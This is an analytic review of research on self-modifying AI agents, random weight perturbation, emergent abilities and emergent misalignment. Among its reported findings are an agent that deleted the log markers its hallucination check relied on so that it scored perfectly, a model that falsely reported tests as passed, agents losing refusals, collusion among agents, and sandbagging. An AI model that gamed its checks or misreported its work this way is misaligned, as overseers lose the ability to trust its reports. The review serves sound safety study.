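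A program can pass its tests after a random edit for two reasons. The edit may have made no difference, for example by deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses. Or it may have changed something that the tests don't check. If an edit makes a payroll program round every tax payment down, but the test cases only involve whole-number payments, the program will still pass even though it is now wrong. The share of edits that pass is therefore an upper limit on the share that are harmless, and more thorough tests bring that limit closer to the true share.

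Avida allows a stricter count for one small program. The researchers took the first program that could perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. The program could still perform EQU in 25 cases (42%), but some of those 25 instructions were needed for other operations or for copying. A change is therefore "harmful" or "neutral" only for a particular task. This difficulty is more striking in language models.

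### Random changes to the weights of language models

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) studied the effect of randomly changing a trained model's weights. They tested Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They made 500 copies of a model, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and compared the copies with the original.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, none of the smallest model's copies did as well as the original, while 64% of the largest model's copies did at least as well. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target number, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. These figures include ties, but the share of copies that improved accuracy by a set margin, such as five percentage points, also rose steadily with model size.

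Random changes to a large model do not usually harm its performance on a single task. The result also exceeds the limit in Fisher's model, where a random step can help at most half the time. Ties may explain some of the excess. Gan and Isola also suggest that training on a huge variety of text produces a compromise between many tasks, and that the weights that are best for any one task lie a short distance away in many directions.

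The compromise also explains why a copy that had improved at one task, such as mathematics, might well have got worse at another, such as chemistry. Gan and Isola scored 500 randomly changed copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story-telling and chemistry. To measure how much the tasks' rankings of the copies differed, they subtracted the average correlation between tasks from 1, so that 0 would mean the rankings were identical and 1 that they were unrelated. The result rose with the size of the model, which means the rankings agreed less in larger models.

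Suppose that a random change has a 60% chance of doing no harm on each of the seven tasks, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it harms none of them is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. The true figure must differ because the tasks are not fully independent, but most random changes to a large model probably still damage something, and checking more tasks reveals more damage. The number of tasks has much the same effect as the number of traits in Fisher's model.

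Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method that uses no gradient. They make 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, score each on 200 practice questions, keep the best 50 and let those vote on every answer. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65% to 85%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers, reached about 69% with the same amount of computation. Voting explains part of this advantage, since the standard methods reached about 79% when they also used 50 votes. Gan and Isola's method did not improve GPT-2, an early model with 0.1 billion weights, and accuracy stayed near zero for networks that had not been trained at all.

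Evolution strategies, a related method, repeat the guessing in rounds. In each round a program adds random noise to the weights of several copies, scores them, and moves the original weights by a weighted average of the noise:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × noise)

Here α sets the size of the step. Each piece of noise is random, but the average gives more weight to the pieces that scored well, so the combined step is a guided change. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of this method on all the weights of language models that have billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impossible. In Gan and Isola's later tests, it raised the Countdown score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10% to 56%, while the two reinforcement-learning methods reached 33% and 35%. Gan is an author of both papers,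 so their results are not independent.

A random step gains very little in a network with billions of weights, so it is puzzling that this works. The reason is probably that only a few directions matter for any one task. Gan and Isola cite a study in which researchers improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training just 13 numbers. If so, finding an improvement by chance is much easier than the number of weights suggests, at least for tasks already within the model's reach.

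### New abilities or better use of old ones

Gan and Isola checked where the gains on GSM8K came from in the 3-billion-weight model. After random guessing and voting, it got 86.7% of the questions right. About three-fifths of the gain, 19.0 percentage points, came from questions that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions that the original had answered wrongly. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 0.7 points on questions that the original had got right.

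Even the 12.3-point gain may reflect little new ability. It is the difference between the vote of 50 copies and a single answer from the original, and voting helps without any change to the weights. When the unchanged model answered each question repeatedly and took a vote, its score on the same test rose from 79.8% to 82.5%. If a change makes a model reliably solve a problem that it previously solved only on some attempts, the model is more useful, but it could already solve the problem.

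Gan and Isola found similar results in a much smaller experiment in the same paper, where they trained a simple network to continue curves. When they trained it on many kinds, including straight lines, waves and sawteeth, random changes brought out the variety it had learned. The changed networks continued a test line in many different ways, all resembling curves from the training, and some of these fitted the line well. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was nearly perfect before any random changes, and the changes added nothing. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful.

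Gan and Isola lean towards this reading for language models too, though they leave open how far beyond the original model random guessing can go. The gains level off as models grow and as the number of copies rises, which may mean that larger improvements lie farther from the original model and need a more systematic search. Testing a few thousand copies cannot settle premise 4. If none of 5,000 copies shows some remarkable ability, its frequency is probably below 0.06%, but that limit is still 600 times the one in a million that Turtel imagines. An arithmetic benchmark would also miss other kinds of ability.

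Random changes to trained models have so far produced frequent, modest gains on particular tasks, mostly by drawing on what the models could already do. A change that draws on an existing ability can still have large effects, as when the citrate-eating bacteria used a part they already had and it transformed their population. A model may likewise have a skill that it doesn't normally show. Gan and Isola discuss work by Tice and colleagues (2025) in which random noise can restore lost performance in models that work below their real ability, whether by design or as a side effect of training. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their own results, because Olmo's training data and methods are public and include nothing meant to hold it back. But if ordinary training has produced a dangerous skill and hidden it, a random change could uncover it after the original model has passed every test.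 Developers can look for such skills by adding random noise to a model before they release it.

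## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite themselves

The bacteria, the Avida programs and the noisy copies of language models all changed at random. Self-changing agents make guided edits, but selection still matters because many edits that look sensible turn out badly.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a program that evolves coding agents by having them write the code for new versions of themselves. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Nobody can prove that for a practical AI system, so the program tests each change instead.

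They began with one agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold. The scaffold had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each new agent then came about in five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. High scores raise an agent's chance, and working offspring lower it.
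2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem that the parent failed to solve. It proposes one improvement that should help with any problem, and writes it up as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out this task on its own code, and the result is a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the costlier of two experiments the top scorers went on to another 140.
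5. The program stores the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. It discards the rest.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the problems and 0.047 if it solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the program picks it about as often as the weaker agent if that one still has none.

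Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported faults in existing Python projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, where they solve exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 51.3% of the new agents in that run could still edit code, although a language model had proposed every change for a reason. Even guided changes to a working system can therefore fail often, at least with language models from 2024.

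The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems that the program used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some gap is likely when a program picks the best of many agents using a short test, because luck alone moves a score on 50 problems by about seven points. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

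Zhang and colleagues also ran the process with parts of it removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 more, the only part of the gain that comes from agents getting better at improving agents. Those 11 points are uncertain, because the full method cost more than twice as much to run as the version in which the first agent made every edit, and because the three repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report are on Polyglot, not SWE-bench.

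The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad edit hampered every later agent. The archive allowed the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent to pass through two agents that scored below their parents. Avida's populations went through similar drops in fitness, but the next mutation had to arrive before the damaged variant died out. An archive removes that time limit, so a self-changing system can take far more detours than a living population can.

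The edits were ordinary ones that a programmer could have thought of. One gave an early agent a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file, and many later improvements built on it. Other edits made agents attempt a problem several times and have a language model choose the best answer. Human programmers had already built agents that did about as well on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues kept the language models' weights fixed and left the rewriting of training to future work. The agents also could not alter the archive, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. The scaffolds became better at using a given model, and the benefit depended on the model. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the first SWE-bench scaffold and 59.5% with the best one, but its score barely rose between the first and best Polyglot scaffolds, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

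Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Hyperagents can also edit their own editing procedure, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this improved performance in more than one field.

### A perfect score from a broken check

Zhang and colleagues used the same process to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running a tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

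To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model only imitating a tool would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. Each agent worked on three problems, and a score of 2 meant that the check found no invented tool use and every call to the model had used a tool.

In 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by inventing results less often. Another reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. The second edit removed the log markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The check then found no invented results, although the model was still producing them.

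This harm came from selection on a poor score, but it is less clear how the edit came about. The code comments describe it as a tidier way to record tool use, and the researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent. The edit may have been a clumsy one that happened to score perfectly, or the language model may have inferred the check from the instruction about the markers. Selection would keep the edit in either case. But this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking program, so foresight probably plays some part.

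The researchers caught the trick by reading the edit, which was a few dozen lines long. The engineers Thomas Cao worries about, who approve changes without properly reviewing them, might well have missed it.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind the savings in Google's data centres, improves programs other than itself. A user describes a problem and supplies a simple program that solves it badly, along with a second program, the evaluator, that scores proposed solutions. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model then alters some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system is most useful where a computer can measure progress clearly, as in mathematics and computing.

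AlphaEvolve's targets have also included circuit design and code produced by compilers, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). The 1% speed-up in Gemini's training feeds back into AlphaEvolve, because Gemini proposes its edits. If each generation of Gemini yielded another 1%, training would be about 10% faster after ten generations. A gain of that size is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is slow for recursive self-improvement.

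Google DeepMind (2026) reports larger gains from later work. AlphaEvolve cut surplus writes to storage in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%, and helped reduce the space software takes up by nearly 9%. It also helped design Google's next generation of AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to the updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

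All these figures come from Google, which sells the system and has no reason to list the attempts that failed. They also measure speed and cost rather than capability. Training a model twice as fast does not in itself make it more capable or dangerous, though its owner can use the savings to train a larger one.

AlphaEvolve still depends heavily on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering, through repeated manual corrections, the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. In this setting, a poor scoring rule usually produces a useless program, and the expert soon notices. But if the program is useful and also has a fault that the evaluator ignores, the fault may go unnoticed.

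### Agents that train themselves

Some systems go further and change the weights of their own language model. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. AgentGen generates varied environments, then planning tasks within them, and trains an agent on those tasks. SEAgent, which operates a computer, studies its recent failures and sets itself harder tasks as it improves.

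In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that only keep what they have learned from systems that also change the procedures that generate, judge and accept later changes. They reserve "recursive development" for the second kind, and note that many current systems are of the first. By this standard the Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial case, because its agents became better at making edits but could not change how the program judged them. Absolute-Zero controls more of the process because it generates its own problems.

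Better scores and more control don't show whether such a system stays safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents stay safe when they change their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they call models and combine the answers). They call the harmful results "misevolution".

#### Changes to the model

To study changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues ran standard safety tests on versions of published systems from before and after self-training. The tests included harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested became less safe, and so did AgentGen. SEAgent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. When the researchers trained two Absolute-Zero models for 200 steps and tested them every 10, safety declined gradually.

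The self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful, so the most likely explanation is forgetting, in which training on one skill weakens others that the new data doesn't exercise. This explanation fits SEAgent best. It fits Absolute-Zero less well because several of its models started from "base" versions, which normally have had little training in refusing requests and so have less to forget. Their safety may have declined partly because they became more likely to carry out any task. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original rate.

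#### Changes to memory

In the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience, while its weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

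The notes had been selected for solving programming problems, and they seem to have pushed the model towards treating every request as one. The model had not forgotten how to refuse, and would presumably do so again if someone deleted the notes. When the researchers added an instruction to treat the notes as reference only, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

A second memory test used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the agent's past experiences so that some shortcut had always earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent that had done well by reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models failed in this way 71.8% of the time on average, and never without the memories. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Because the researchers chose the cases to mislead, the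 high rates are weak evidence of how often real experience would be this misleading.

A longer version of the test comes closer to the sudden change that premise 4 describes. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers checked it with ten questions after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Chance probably affected when that customer appeared, but the damage came from the rating, which rewarded the agent for pleasing the customer and did not account for the company's loss. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run, and ten questions measure only roughly how abrupt it was.

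#### Changes to tools and workflow

To test how agents create and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues set 25 pairs of tasks. The first task gave the agent reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive file. The second invited it to reuse the tool where that could be dangerous, such as on a file rigged to overwrite part of the system. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the tool itself was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Language models write insecure code anyway, so this figure does not measure how much self-modification added to the risk. But reuse does make flaws persist, because the agent keeps using the same careless function in later tasks.

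The agents also did badly with other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of them. When the prompt told it to judge first whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0%. The model therefore failed mostly because it had not checked whether the projects were safe, not because of forgetting or a lack of ability.

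A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for solving harmless coding exercises. Afterwards, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, down from 36.3%. The winning workflow looks harmless. The model makes three separate attempts, and a further step combines them into the best answer.

Making three attempts accounts for most of the fall in refusals. If one attempt ends in refusal 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three do so 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. Whenever at least one attempt complies, the last step can select it, and that step tends to select detailed code over a refusal. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match with 5.6% is partly luck, but explaining the fall does not require any change in the model's values or knowledge. The best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine had also developed the method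 of using several attempts and a judge. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their agents, but a method that helps with coding can weaken refusals without any sign of this in a coding score.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, make the stronger claim that an agent can pass a tipping point, after which it stops following its training and follows whatever its surroundings reward. The agents' weights don't change in their experiments. After every round, the researchers add the agent's choice and its reward to the text it reads before the next round.

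In the first test, an agent solves mathematics problems and may use a coding tool. It loses 0.5 units more by using the tool than by answering directly. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, so the tool is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. Han and colleagues gave the agents easy problems and then tested them on hard ones.

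After five rounds, a small model called Qwen3-4B used the tool on 24.8% of the hard problems, down from 45.2%. Tool use fell further in versions with extra training in it. In one of them it fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 45.2%, below the 50.3% of the model without the extra training. Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems, but the agents had carried the habit over to hard ones, where it was wrong.

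These figures do not show a tipping point, which would appear as little change followed by a sudden one. Tool use in the worst-hit version fell most at the start, from 57.3% to 41.4%, and then to 32.5%, 26.8%, 22.3% and 17.2%. The accuracy figures are also noisy. Another trained version fell to 43.3% after two rounds but was back at 52.2% after three.

The second test does have a tipping point, which Han and colleagues built into the rules. Eight agents each decide whether to collude. If enough of them do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%, and if too few do, it shrinks by 20%. The other agents' capital stays the same. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average when success is more likely than not. With a threshold of four colluders, the more effective of two versions of training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. Every agent then saw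 what the others had done. In one game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

With a threshold of six or eight, the same process had the opposite effect. Early attempts at collusion failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round. Experience can evidently support or weaken the trained behaviour, depending on whether that behaviour or collusion is rewarded. The harm again came from the rewards, which the agents interpreted correctly.

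In a third test, groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. An agent broke the rules if it failed to push in its own side's direction. Violations grew over six rounds in the untrained Qwen model and in GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed low in the Qwen version trained to keep to its role. The training held in this one test out of three, so the paper's conclusion that it offers only limited defence seems to understate how well it worked.

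It is also doubtful whether these agents evolved. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it makes changes that outlast the session, is guided by some measure of success, and decides for itself when to make them. It expressly excludes agents that simply add every interaction to a store, which is close to what Han and colleagues' agents do. Yet the same review cites alignment tipping as confirmation that small disturbances can grow into catastrophic misalignment. A 4-billion-weight model's habit of skipping a calculator is weak evidence for that claim.

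### From small tests to frontier systems

Random mutation caused none of the harm in these experiments. Most of it came from selection or learning on a score that left something out, and some of it probably came from forgetting. The experiments are therefore weak support for the argument about a rare lucky change, but good evidence for the milder claim that guided change can have side effects that surprise the people who started it. The side effects also appeared after a few steps rather than millions of trials. The deletion of the markers took two edits, and the loss of refusals took three rounds of note-taking.

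The harm was mostly a loss of caution. Refusing less often does not make an agent more capable, so these results are evidence about how a system uses its abilities, and much less about whether those abilities reach a dangerous level. But a loss of caution can be dangerous in a model that is already able to do serious damage and is kept from doing it by its refusals.

The percentages are not forecasts for the strongest current models, because the researchers chose tasks on which they expected trouble, and several of the models were small or are now old. Size alone does not seem to protect a model, since the coding agent whose refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points ran on the largest model in its family. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the same year, had results at opposite ends of the range on the memory test, so it is hard to predict how a model will fare from its general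 ability.

A more basic difference is that in nearly all these experiments, the researchers selected versions only for performance and didn't test for safety until the end. A careful developer would test each new version for safety and reject the unsafe ones, as Gong and colleagues recommend. That should prevent a good part of the losses that Shao and colleagues measured, because they were large and ordinary tests revealed them. It would do less against faults like the deleted markers, because once a safety test helps decide which versions survive, selection also favours versions that defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues needed 150 versions to find one that did this, and a large developer tries many more.

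Lasting changes also make mistakes harder to undo. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that writes and keeps its own skills, and the effects of all 40 persisted. In an agent that saves nothing, they would have ended with the session. Faults that an agent picks up by itself, without an attack, can persist in the same way. Someone who finds such a fault in a note or a tool can delete it. If the fault is in the weights, the developer can restore an earlier copy, but usually loses whatever else the model has learned since.

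## Measurements of trained models: do abilities and faults appear suddenly?

The self-changing agents mostly lost caution or made better use of abilities their models already had, so they are weak evidence about whether new abilities appear suddenly. Researchers have studied that question more directly by training language models of several sizes, giving them the same tests and looking for jumps in their scores.

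### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One test required models to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

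An ability missing from the largest existing model can still appear in a larger one. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of design. But size was not the only factor. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice as large had not, perhaps because its training data was better.

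Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that an answer needs L correct steps, such as the digits of a sum, and that the model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

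| Accuracy per step | Whole answers right (10 steps) | Whole answers right (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

A model that improves steadily at single steps seems to learn a 50-step task all at once. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 such questions.

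Schaeffer and colleagues found that two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. One rule gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above all the rest. When they instead counted the wrong digits in answers to arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also produced sudden jumps in the scores of image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule, though they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps in these networks.

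The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that giving credit only for fully correct answers can hide steady progress. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was improving while the scores were still close to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

The strict score is often the one that matters for judging danger. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and one mistake ends the attempt, an attacker who gets nine steps right still fails. Improving accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 then raises the chance of success from 11% to 60%. A change to the scaffold can have a similar effect without any change to the model. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, an accuracy of 0.80 per step becomes 0.96, and the chance of completing all ten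 steps rises to 66%.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore makes such a jump easier to understand, but does not reduce its consequences. It also means that someone who measures a model's success on the single steps can estimate when the model will start to succeed at the whole task. They would need to know which steps make up the dangerous task, and the estimate will be rough because real steps are not independent.

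### What scoring leaves unexplained

Some abilities still appear abruptly under scoring that gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 30 models, trained for the study on the same text, by their training loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, however large they were. On eight of the tests, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and school mathematics problems, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about 11% on average.

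For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which changes by degrees. Improvement still began suddenly, but the scores then climbed gradually. Developers can forecast the loss of a larger model quite well, which would help them predict when such an ability will begin if they knew the loss at which improvement starts. They cannot work out that loss from models that have not yet reached it.

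A few abilities require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers, whichever scoring rule is used.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, was too noisy to read, showed no trend or broke through suddenly. Most of the unpredictable results were therefore not sudden jumps. The pattern also depended on details of the set-up. On the same set of common-sense questions, one project's results rose and fell while another's followed a clean trend.

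The finding is consistent with Du and colleagues' neater curves, because they kept the data and model design fixed, whereas a company building its next model usually changes both. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they think better methods may make forecasts more reliable. For now, though, a developer who has tested small models has a poor basis for predicting what a large one can do.

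### Chance and the random seed

Most studies of jumps train only one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines their starting weights and the order of their training examples. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

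At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed, although they had the same design and training material. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a jump where success became more common than failure, and would have attributed it to that size.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so the scoring did not create them. The models as a whole also showed one sudden change. No model below a minimum size could do the task, but once models had a third layer, some did it very well. Most models of that size still failed, so a developer who trained only one would probably not have noticed that the ability had become possible.

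Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the last layers to random values and trained them further. They did this with 80 different resets. Questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, made up one tenth of the new training data. Copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The first group had not relearned how to answer in the required form. All copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher.

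This ability is modest, and resetting a few layers is a poor substitute for training from scratch. But the copies' loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so anyone monitoring training by loss, the usual measure of progress, could not have told which copies had the ability.

Zhao and colleagues' study is the closest evidence there is that chance decides whether an ability appears. It partly supports premise 4, since two runs of the same plan can produce systems with different abilities. But it also counts against the premise, because the lucky outcomes were common, not one in a million. At larger sizes nearly every model learned to add longer numbers, and luck mostly affected how early the ability appeared.

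Luck of this kind can still mislead a developer. If one seed in ten succeeds at a given size, five trial models will all fail 59% of the time. The developer might then conclude that models of that size are safe and train a sixth that is not. Nobody has tested whether the strongest current models vary this much, because companies rarely train such a model twice.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same randomness in when abilities appear within a single training run. They used Pythia, a family of small models whose developers saved versions throughout training, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten models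 at each of the two largest sizes did. Among the models that learned it, the timing varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very small and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. Late in training, those versions are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1% of the 143,000-step run.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced part of the cause to the transformer's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the prediction of the next one. The jump came when several heads began to focus on the relevant earlier numbers instead of spreading their attention evenly. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version could do the task too. It already had almost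 everything else it needed, much as most of the instructions for EQU were in place before the last mutation in Avida.

Developers could in principle look for abilities that lack only one such part. But Baherwani and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for and had a later version to copy from. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards.

### Single tests and combined indices

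Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability with a single example, because different examples of the same task became solvable at slightly different times. A test that averages many examples blurs these jumps together. Combining whole tests into an index has the same effect on a larger scale.

In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, was 0.5%. By September it was 62.7%, measured with the software that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses to compare models on equal terms. Over the same months, an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests rose at a nearly steady rate.

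These two results are compatible. Suppose that 100 abilities each appear within a single day, on dates spread evenly over ten years. An index that averages them will rise by ten points a year and never jump. A steady index is therefore not evidence that particular abilities arrive gradually. Similarly, a leap on one test does not mean that models have become more capable in general by the same amount, especially if the test is well known and companies have reason to work towards it.

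Strict scoring may also exaggerate the leap on ARC-AGI-3. If each puzzle needed 50 correct actions in a row, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would correspond to a rise in accuracy per action from 90% to 99%. Errors would still have fallen tenfold within six months, which is fast.

The better measure depends on where the danger comes from. The index should give some warning if the danger comes from competence at many kinds of work, but because it averages many tests, it could fail to show the emergence of a single skill that is dangerous by itself, such as finding security holes.

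### A fault that spread from code to everything else

Developers at least try to test for abilities they expect, but a fault can appear in behaviour that nobody thought to connect with the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave finished language models a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not tell the user about. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

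Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against what its makers and users want. "Emergent" here means that the fault spreads unexpectedly, not that it appears suddenly as models get larger. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes. The later version of their study, Betley, Warncke and colleagues' *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

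After OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it did so more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary (Nature Asia, 2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. This shows that the fault spread beyond coding, but because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

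*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as teaching material did not become misaligned either. This second control is more informative because it shows that insecure code does not have this effect in every context. The original examples implied that the assistant is willing to harm the person it is working for, and the misaligned models seem to have learned this.

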